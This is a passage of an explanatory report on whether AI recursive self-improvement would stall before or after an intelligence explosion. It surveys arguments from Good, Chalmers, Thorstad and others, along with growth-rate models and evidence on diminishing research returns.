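# Will AI self-improvement hit a wall before or after an intelligence explosion?

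## What would an intelligence explosion be, and what would count as a wall?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, and progress accelerates until AI far exceeds human ability. The loop of AI improving AI is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it can run with or without humans in it. The idea is about sixty years old. For most of that time it was speculation about machines nobody knew how to build, and academics largely left it to science-fiction writers and internet forums. But in September 2026, 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, told heads of government to prepare for an intelligence explosion. According to the summary of their paper, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence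 Explosion?* (2026), it would squeeze years of AI progress into months or less.

Hardly anyone thinks such a process could go on forever. A "wall" is whatever would eventually stop it or slow it for good. People disagree about where the wall is. If it is far above human ability, the explosion comes first, but a wall close to human ability would stop or slow self-improvement too early for an explosion to happen.

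### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper that opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
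2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

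The first three steps are close to being true by definition. The fourth introduces the explosion, and Good passed over it quickly. The philosopher David Chalmers examined it more closely in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. That machine can presumably design something better than its makers could. But for the process to take off, it has to design a machine more intelligent than itself by a decent margin, and each successor has to do the same. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack.

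The thesis only has to hold for long enough to produce superintelligence, though, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers's own standard is a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. If superintelligence required a hundredfold increase in intelligence, and each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would be enough, and Good's conclusion would stand even if the thesis failed after that.

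### Two senses of "singularity"

Most people associate an intelligence explosion with the word "singularity", which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and he called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel an "opaque wall across the future", but he meant a limit on foresight, not the limit on progress that this report considers.

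Vinge's is a loose sense of the word: a break in history, brought about by an intelligence explosion. The strict sense comes from mathematics, where a quantity has a singularity if it reaches infinity at some finite point. Chalmers, who distinguishes several senses himself, shows how self-improvement could in principle produce the strict kind. Let a machine need two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and let every successor be able to repeat the trick. The first round takes two years. The next takes one, because the designer now works twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total,

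2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …,

never exceeds 4. Infinitely many generations therefore fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level before the four years are up.

This is physically impossible, because the available energy is finite and, if current theories are right, so is the speed at which anything can compute. By the thirty-first round, a machine would have to design and produce its successor in about 0.06 seconds.

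A limit on speed would rule out a singularity in the strict sense but barely delay one in the loose sense. Suppose Chalmers's numbers hold, except that speed levels off after ten rounds at roughly a thousand times its starting value, while intelligence keeps growing by 10% per round. Intelligence no longer becomes infinite within four years, but each later round takes only about 17 hours. The machines still reach a hundred times the original intelligence at round 49, about a month after the four years are over.

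The example assumes that the 10% gains keep coming, which sceptics deny, so it doesn't show that an explosion will happen. It does show that the objection "nothing can grow for ever" doesn't rule out AI far surpassing humans.

### What the hypothesis claims

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, states the modern hypothesis more carefully, in three parts: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

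The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Plenty of people doubt that general intelligence is a single thing, or that anyone could measure it in a machine. Chalmers replies that the argument works just as well with any ability that an AI can use to improve that same ability, such as programming skill, so long as other abilities that people care about rise along with it. That condition might fail, because an AI could become extraordinarily good at writing software and remain mediocre at, say, diplomacy.

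Growth can accelerate and still be slow. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year is growing exponentially, but at 2% a year, Thorstad points out, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most authors have meant something faster, called hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage itself keeps rising. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months, which is a singularity in the strict sense.

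The discontinuity is the point at which human destiny rests with machines several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. The argument needs growth to last until that point, so a short spurt is not enough. Thorstad gives world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to the trend and projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the total flattening out at around 11 billion by 2100. The fast growth was real, but it was not a reliable guide to the eventual total. Thorstad thinks believers in an intelligence explosion have not given good enough reasons to expect machine intelligence to be different.

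### What the loop runs on

Good and Vinge could say little about how machines would improve machines, but we can now be more concrete. The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. As *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes it, developers first train the network to predict how text continues, using large collections of books, web pages and source code. They then train it further on selected examples of reasoning and on tasks whose results they can evaluate, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. After training, they can get more out of the same model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, or by giving it tools and stored notes.

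Researchers can seldom work out on paper which changes to this recipe will help, so they run experiments. They train a model with a change, often using a small model to save money, measure how it does, and keep what works. Progress therefore depends on people with ideas, data for models to learn from, time for the runs to finish, and compute, the computing power that comes from chips and electricity. The final training run and the experiments that lead up to it draw on the same stock of chips.

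AI enters the loop by taking over some of the researchers' work, including writing code, preparing training tasks and running experiments. GovAI estimates that thousands of people now work on the most advanced systems. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Chips are much harder to multiply, so a good deal of the recent debate is about a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms alone. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the test for one is whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate progress even if neither compute nor the number of human researchers grows.

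### Ceilings, diminishing returns and scarce inputs

The simplest kind of wall is a ceiling on ability, a level that no amount of effort can exceed. Noughts and crosses has one, because a bright child can soon learn never to lose, and then even the best player in the world can only draw against her. The laws of physics probably set a ceiling on intelligence in general too, but it would prevent an explosion only if it were not far above the human level.

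With diminishing returns, by contrast, further improvements remain possible, but each takes more research effort than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish to catch, in the shallows, go first, and the wait between catches stretches from minutes to hours to weeks. A bigger crew can keep the catch up for a while. RSI is unusual because it produces better AI, which then does more research. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

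Chalmers describes a case in which self-improvement continues forever without becoming an intelligence explosion. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every system is better than its predecessor, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

The remaining possibility is a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits the whole process however plentiful the others become. A bakery with one oven, already full, sells hardly any more bread after hiring ten more bakers. In AI research the bottleneck might be compute for experiments, fresh data, or the weeks that a large training run takes. It might also be human attention: if a few tasks stay hard to automate, a million artificial researchers could end up waiting for a few thousand people. Unlike a ceiling, a bottleneck can sometimes be relieved by spending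 money, as when the baker buys a second oven, so people usually argue about how fast that can happen and how much it would cost.

Wars and laws could also halt the process, but they are not walls, because a wall is a reason the process cannot continue at speed even if people allow it. Chalmers treats them separately, as "defeaters", and thought the most likely reason for an explosion not to occur was unwillingness or deliberate prevention.

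### Where the wall might stand

One position is that no self-improvement loop forms at all. In the version Chalmers describes, humans are not intelligent enough to build anything more intelligent than themselves, so the first step never happens. In a more current version, AI helps researchers the way a good compiler or a faster chip does, but the help doesn't compound.

How plausible that is depends on what one counts as a loop. *Efficiency vs Capability* says that some version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also defines RSI broadly enough to include cases where the gains "quickly fizzle out". Sunehag's definition is much stricter. Each system must help produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements with less work, generation after generation. A laboratory could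 speed up a great deal without meeting that standard, by applying more machine labour to problems that keep getting harder. In 2026 it is hard to deny that a loop exists on the broad definition, but whether one exists on Sunehag's is an open question.

On the early-wall view, the loop forms and then fades near or slightly above human level. Vinge sketched such a future. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most of his colleagues supposed, he thought hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. The result would be some very powerful machines, a golden age, and "an end of progress". On the late-wall view, the loop carries AI far past human level before it fades. Chalmers leans this way. He accepts that physics sets limits but sees no reason to think that human brains are near them.

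Both views therefore accept a limit but disagree about where it is. People sometimes express the early-wall view by saying that the singularity lies beyond the wall. They mean that there may well be conceivable machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, but that self-improvement stops before it reaches them. The slogan is easy to misuse because "singularity" has two senses. In the strict sense, the slogan is trivially true, since infinity lies beyond any wall, and even a firm believer in superintelligence can agree with it. It becomes a substantive claim about how soon the returns run out only if "singularity" is meant loosely, and the fact that the universe is finite doesn't establish that claim.

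Much could still change even if the wall came early. Chalmers notes that a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. Millions of tireless researchers no more gifted than the best humans might transform science within a few years, even if none of them could design anything smarter than itself. There is also no sharp line between the two views. A process that stopped at three times the ability of the best human, if that could be measured, would fit neither view well.

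## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade out?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to show how a self-improvement loop can either speed up or fade. One AI system, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two systems, which together write two papers a month.

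Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. Suppose each takes three times as many papers: 2, then 6, then 18. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. If each takes one and a half times as many (2, then 3, then 4.5), ideas still get harder to find, but the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into eight months.

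### The growth equation

The usual way to make this precise comes from the economics of growth, where Charles Jones introduced a version of the following equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · R · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of compute can do, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. R is the research input, δ is a constant that sets the scale, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportional rise per unit of time:

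growth rate = δ · R · A^(−β)

If β were 0, a research team of fixed size could raise A by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 1, the team has to double each time A doubles to keep that percentage steady, and if β is 2, it has to quadruple. So with any positive β and a fixed number of researchers, A's growth rate falls. In Jones's account of the ordinary economy, technology keeps growing exponentially only because the population grows, and the number of researchers grows with it.

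AI changes what R depends on. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number that the chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate = constant · A^(1−β)

If β is below 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If β is 1, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If β is above 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

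Researchers usually express this through the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. In this simple model, r equals 1/β. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.41 times as much research as the last (the square root of 2), but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice the research with twice the researchers, so the time doesn't change. Progress therefore speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

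The table shows three values of r over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement. One unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | When A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 units | at about 3.4 units |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 units | never |
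| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 units | never |

If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold improvement (about ten doublings) takes a little over three months with an r of 2, ten months with an r of 1, and about 85 years with an r of 0.5. With an r of 2, infinitely many more doublings would follow within about three days, which is a singularity in the strict sense.

Growth in the bottom row slows but never stops. With an r of 0.5, A rises by the same absolute amount in every unit of time, so growth is linear and the percentage gain shrinks towards zero. The slowdown can also be gradual. Eth and Davidson work through an r of 0.7, where each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They guess that this is similar to the yearly improvement of the leading AI systems at the time they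 wrote, counting better software, better chips and higher spending together. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out runaway acceleration, but progress could still be fast in the first year.

Without deliberate control, an r of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence. But Eth and Davidson point out that people might hold progress near that point by tightening restrictions when AI seems to be moving too fast and loosening them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with COVID lockdowns. Otherwise, whether self-improvement speeds up or fades out depends heavily on the actual value of r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* offers methods for measuring r, and estimates for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1.

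### What the simple version leaves to one side

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the pace of research, because they duplicate each other's work and have to share the same chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, account for this with a parameter p, where doubling the number of artificial researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. The table above assumes that p is 1, but Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is 0.3, which means that doubling the researchers would speed up progress by only about 23%.

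With p in the model, r becomes p/β instead of 1/β. The dividing line stays at 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually on either side of it. If r is 2 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes about 0.90 times as long as the last. Ten doublings then take 6.5 units of time, and the model reaches infinity at about 10.1 units. So r determines whether progress accelerates but not how sharply, and two people who agree that r is 2 could still expect quite different futures.

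A bigger simplification is that A measures only efficiency, so in the toy model the chips run more and more AI systems, none of them cleverer than the first. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says that such models describe a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards these models as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could always work on making AI smarter when that helped more than making it cheaper. If a gain in ability speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, Eth and Davidson count it as one doubling. This keeps the equation usable, but someone has to estimate how many extra copies a given gain in ability is worth.

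### Felten's logarithm

The equation also assumes that research capacity rises in proportion to A. The computer scientist Edward Felten doubted that intelligence feeds back on itself so strongly. In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he considered a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 on some scale might then gain 3 points a year, while one with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would gain only 6. After a time T, intelligence is roughly T · log(T), which grows barely faster than a straight line. Each machine is still better at designing machines than the one before, but there is no intelligence explosion. The outcome is close to the bottom row of the table.

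Felten's evidence was computer chess. Players' strength is measured on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means the stronger player can expect to win 64% of the time. From the 1980s onwards, the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for over thirty years, even though computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. Felten reasoned that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially growing intelligence would bring only linear gains in design ability.

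This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength that determines the odds of winning. Each additional 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8. The same programs' progress over the same years therefore looks linear when plotted as ratings and exponential when plotted as odds against a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for predicting how much a better machine would speed up the design of its successor.

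Felten found it very plausible that machine design behaves this way, given what computer scientists know about how much harder problems get as they grow, though he didn't claim to know that it does. He concluded that people who predict an explosion need to argue that the returns are better than logarithmic. That seems right, because Good's argument alone doesn't rule out Felten's equation.

### The time round the loop

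All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in efficiency immediately fed back into research. But people or machines must design, train, test and deploy each new system before it can help. The time this takes is the generation time, and Ord's main result is that it matters far more than earlier models implied.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to A². If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the system instead improves in rounds that each take one unit of time, adding A² to A in each round, A has only reached 2 by then. Its successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows very quickly, but it is still finite after every round.

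More generally, no process can reach infinity in a finite number of finite steps. Ord proves that a loop made of separate rounds produces a singularity in the strict sense only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The generation time has to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The gains have to add up to more than any finite total.

Chalmers's example of machines that each take half as long as their predecessor meets both conditions. His other example, in which each gain in intelligence is half the size of the previous one, fails the second condition.

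The first condition is harder to meet because rounds can shrink towards zero and still take unlimited time in total. If they take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, they never produce a singularity, however large the gain in each round. If they take 1 year, 1/4 year, 1/9 year, 1/16 year and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into less than two years, and ability would become infinite in that time even if each round added only a single point.

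Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI development are short. For example, an AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the code that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out if nothing else changed. Improving the main training process takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

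Growth can eventually outrun every exponential and still be finite at every date. The power-law equation rules this out because, when A grows at a rate proportional to a power of A, growth that outruns every exponential always reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this is an accident of the formula. If the rate is proportional to A · log(A) instead, A outruns every exponential but stays finite. This could happen if A counts artificial researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the population grows. Continuous models need a rather special formula to produce such growth, but models with separate rounds normally produce it if the gains accelerate and the generation time has a lower limit.

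If a measure of AI ability rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and keeps to that pattern, it will have risen about 310-fold after a year. The curve is not heading for infinity on any particular date, though an economist used to the standard equation might infer that it is.

Ord's result concerns only the strict sense of "singularity", so it doesn't show that the wall comes early. The stepwise example above still passed three million in its fifth round. Ord also warns that RSI could be dangerous even if it only multiplied the speed of progress by ten and left the shape of the curve unchanged, since the world would then get a decade of AI progress every year.

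His own sketch of a plausible explosion has two limits. At first, human researchers improve AI exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall towards machine speed, and growth is faster than exponential for as long as they keep falling. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again if each round still brings the same percentage gain, but it is much faster than before. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens.

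The length of each round of self-improvement could matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each round yields a 10% gain. Six-month rounds would then give a 21% gain in a year, while week-long rounds would give roughly a 140-fold improvement.

A curve can also reach infinity for a less dramatic reason. If an AI system becomes perfectly reliable at some type of task, the average time it works before making a mistake goes to infinity, while the share of tasks it does correctly only reaches 100%. Ord makes the same point about the research group METR's "time horizon", which is based on how long a task takes a skilled human and whether AI can complete it. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on the kinds of task METR tests, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

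### Recursive criticality

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people to whom each infected person passes the disease. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to improvements in AI. His reproduction number is

recursive gain × share that gets through ÷ frontier hardness

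Recursive gain is how much a small step in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of this gain gets through, because AI-written code may fail its tests, and good ideas may wait for a human reviewer or a chance to run an experiment. Frontier hardness is how much harder further progress becomes after the same small step. Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on the ratio of the gain that gets through to frontier hardness. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects of each improvement die away.

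For the simple growth equation, this number is r. If we measure ability by the logarithm of efficiency, which is close to Burtsev's definition, the gain that gets through is p and the hardness is β, so their ratio is p/β. Burtsev's version is more flexible because all three quantities can change as AI improves, so a loop can move from one side of the line to the other.

In his basic model, a laboratory that doubles its budget makes faster progress but also uses up the easy improvements faster, so its reproduction number doesn't change. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A laboratory might be improving quickly only because it spends heavily, with a reproduction number well below 1. Progress at a laboratory that has just passed 1 might look no different from before, because amplification starts very slowly.

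Burtsev also includes a delay between making an improvement and gaining extra research ability from it, much like Ord's generation time. However much money a laboratory spends, a small advantage can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each delay. If that number is 2 and the delay is six months, the advantage at most doubles every six months. To go faster, the laboratory has to shorten the delay or increase the reproduction number.

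Burtsev simulates several futures that differ only in recursive gain to show how these parts interact. On a scale of ability, he sets artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly human-level competence) at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the frontier of the current approach to AI at 1. The delay is half a year, and hardness increases without limit as AI approaches the frontier. He assumes AGI would arrive in 2050 without recursive gain, a date he takes from surveys of experts. The peak reproduction numbers below come from his formula.

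| Recursive gain | Peak reproduction number | Years from 2026 to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The second row never comes close to self-amplification, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would with no feedback. In the third row, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 for a while but falls below it well before AGI, and the wait from AGI to superintelligence still shrinks from 72 years to 12. The last row is the only one with anything like an explosion, with AGI and superintelligence arriving within six months of each other. Although crossing 1 is mathematically important, it doesn't determine how dramatic the outcome is in these simulations.

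The years aren't forecasts. Burtsev says that no direct measurements yet constrain the recursive gain or the hardness, and he chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The simulations also can't help us choose between the early-wall and late-wall views, because they place superintelligence at 0.8 and the frontier at 1. Every row therefore reaches superintelligence eventually, including the one with no recursive gain. On the early-wall view, the frontier would be below 0.8, and no amount of recursive gain would lead to superintelligence.

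Burtsev also thinks the frontier can move. A new type of model or training method could push it outwards, which would lower hardness and could restart a loop that had faded. Self-improvement might then come in several bursts with slow periods between them. He also shows that a single laboratory may be the wrong thing to measure. Three laboratories can each have a reproduction number below 1 while the group's is above 1, if an advance at one raises productivity at the others and some of the benefit returns to the first.

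### Where the ceiling comes from

A model with a constant r has no ceiling on A. A eventually passes every finite level, by a definite date if r is above 1 and more slowly if r is below 1. This is because returns diminish in the same way at every scale, so the thousandth doubling is harder than the 999th by the same factor that made the second harder than the first. Ord notes that diminishing returns of this kind can never halt progress, but that progress could easily halt under a slightly more flexible equation.

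Nobody in the debate thinks that r stays constant. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall to 0 at the physical limits of software, where more research would bring no further progress. To represent this, Davidson and Houlden choose how many doublings away the ceiling is and lower r by an equal amount after each doubling, so that it reaches 0 at the ceiling.

In the first row of the table at the start of this section, r begins at 2. If the ceiling is 20 doublings away, at about a million times the starting efficiency, their rule implies that r falls to 1 after ten doublings, and acceleration ends there. Nearly all the progress still happens quickly, well before the ceiling is reached. The first 17 doublings take about 5 units of time in total, while the last one alone takes 126.

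The first ten doublings take 3.3 units of time with no ceiling, 3.4 with a ceiling at a trillion times the starting efficiency, and 3.6 with a ceiling at a million times. Even after this thousandfold improvement, it would be hard to tell the three cases apart from the total time. Individual doublings differ more. The tenth takes 0.04, 0.06 and 0.11 units respectively, so very precise records might show that r was falling. Estimating where r would reach 0 would still require assuming that it keeps falling in the same way. Davidson and Houlden's equation doesn't give the distance to the ceiling, so they estimate it separately, with what they describe as a fair amount of guesswork.

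## Why expect diminishing returns to stop an explosion before it starts?

The growth equation doesn't give the value of r or the distance to the ceiling, so supporters of the early-wall view argue mostly by analogy. They point to fields where research has become steadily less productive, and to feedback loops that sped up for a while and then stopped. These analogies are good reasons to expect a wall somewhere, but very few are reasons to expect it near human level.

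### Ideas get harder to find

The best evidence for diminishing returns comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested whether a fixed number of researchers can keep something improving by the same percentage every year. They defined research productivity as the yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number the money could have hired.

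Bloom and colleagues' most famous case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. The size of the fall depends on whose spending is counted, ranging from 8-fold on the most conservative measure to 352-fold if only Intel and AMD are included. They still gave a figure of more than 18 when the *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2020.

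"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in almost every area it examines. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady.

Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion uses the Moore's law figure and evidence from medicine and farming. For every billion dollars of research spending, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He sees no reason for AI research to be an exception. He thinks returns diminish mainly because any researcher, human or machine, will make the easy discoveries first, though machines may cope better than people with the growing mass of existing knowledge. Even a mild loss in each cycle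 of self-improvement would become large over many cycles.

However, falling research productivity doesn't slow growth if the number of researchers rises fast enough. Moore's law is itself an example. Productivity fell eighteenfold while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, so the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years and ended up about three million times higher. In an intelligence explosion, AI itself would supply the extra researchers, so the key quantity is β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated β for several fields, and the last column of the table gives the r that each estimate implies in the simplest model.

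| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r (1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of US companies, over three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.1–0.2 |

Chips have by far the mildest diminishing returns in the table, although sceptics cite them as a prime example of the problem. Research productivity fell quickly because demand for better chips drew in so many researchers, who used up ideas faster. Suppose those researchers had been programs running on the chips they were improving, and that doubling the transistors had doubled the number of programs. After ten doublings, another 1% gain would have needed four times as many researchers as at the start, but there would have been about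 a thousand times as many. Each doubling would have taken a little over half as long as the one before. Even the 352-fold measure implies an r of about 2.6.

The other rows support Thorstad's argument better. With a β of 3.4, ten doublings would make further gains about 17 billion times harder, and a thousandfold increase in researchers would be nowhere near enough. But the rows aren't strictly comparable, because a doubling is a much bigger achievement in some fields than in others. The number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, whereas economy-wide productivity, growing at about 1.5% a year, takes nearly half a century to double. The table also doesn't show which row AI research most resembles. The study is strong evidence that returns diminish, which most people on both sides accept, but it doesn't show that they diminish steeply enough to stop self-improvement. Thorstad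 himself allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that science is possibly the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and that science advances only linearly, however much effort goes into it. He argued that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

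Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He broadly agreed with Chollet that recent science shows diminishing returns, but blamed human bureaucracies and each new scientist's need to learn everything from scratch, problems that a unified machine mind might not have.

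So Thorstad attributes falling research productivity mainly to the problems, while Yudkowsky attributes it mainly to the researchers. We can't tell from the economic data who is right, because productivity would fall in the same way whether ideas had become scarcer or laboratories had become worse run. Chollet's claim that progress in physics is "linear" is also hard to test, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

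Another possibility, which Chalmers also described, is that the gains shrink so quickly that they never add up to much. Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, offers this as one of six arguments against runaway growth. In his version, each improvement is half the size of the last, and the AI never gets beyond twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, responded to all six arguments. His answer to this one is the harmonic series,

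1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

whose total has no limit, as in Ord's example of shrinking generation times.

That is correct, but the harmonic series grows very slowly. An AI that followed it would need more than 12,000 generations to reach ten times its original intelligence, which would take almost 240 years at one generation a week. Yampolskiy's example shows that intelligence could grow without limit despite diminishing returns, but not that it could grow fast enough for an explosion. Neither he nor Walsh had evidence about how quickly the gains from improving AI shrink.

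### Physical limits

Thorstad also uses Moore's law in his argument from physics. Packing more transistors into the same area makes chips harder to power without overheating, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He expects any route to better AI to meet obstacles like these eventually, which will slow growth at least while people look for ways around them.

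But the limits on Moore's law came very late. By Thorstad's own figures, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If improvements to AI continued for anything like that long, physical limits would not prevent an explosion.

Thorstad answers that a huge increase in hardware may bring only a small increase in intelligence. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over those fifty years. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale used, as it did with Felten's chess ratings, and Walsh notes that the same is true of claims that intelligence grows exponentially. Still, Thorstad is right that believers in an explosion have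 to say what they are measuring, and why more of it would make an AI better at designing AI.

Yudkowsky calls the general mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". He points out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but you still can't survive one in a fireproof suit. Yampolskiy similarly suggests that the limits on intelligence may be too distant to affect how self-improvement looks to us.

Walsh accepts that human intelligence may be far below the limit, but he sees little reason to assume it is. He adds that some limits might come from complexity rather than physics. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate, based on primate brain sizes, that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit, but Walsh offers no evidence of one near human level.

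### Problems that grow too hard

Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers barely help. A salesman planning the shortest round trip through 10 cities has about 181,000 possible routes, and with 20 cities he has about 60 million billion. Writers including the technologist Ramez Naam have argued that designing intelligence may be similar, with each step up so much harder than the last that self-improvement fades out.

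The essayist Gwern rebuilds the argument step by step in *Complexity no Bar to AI*:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are hard in this way, so any agent can handle only small versions of them.
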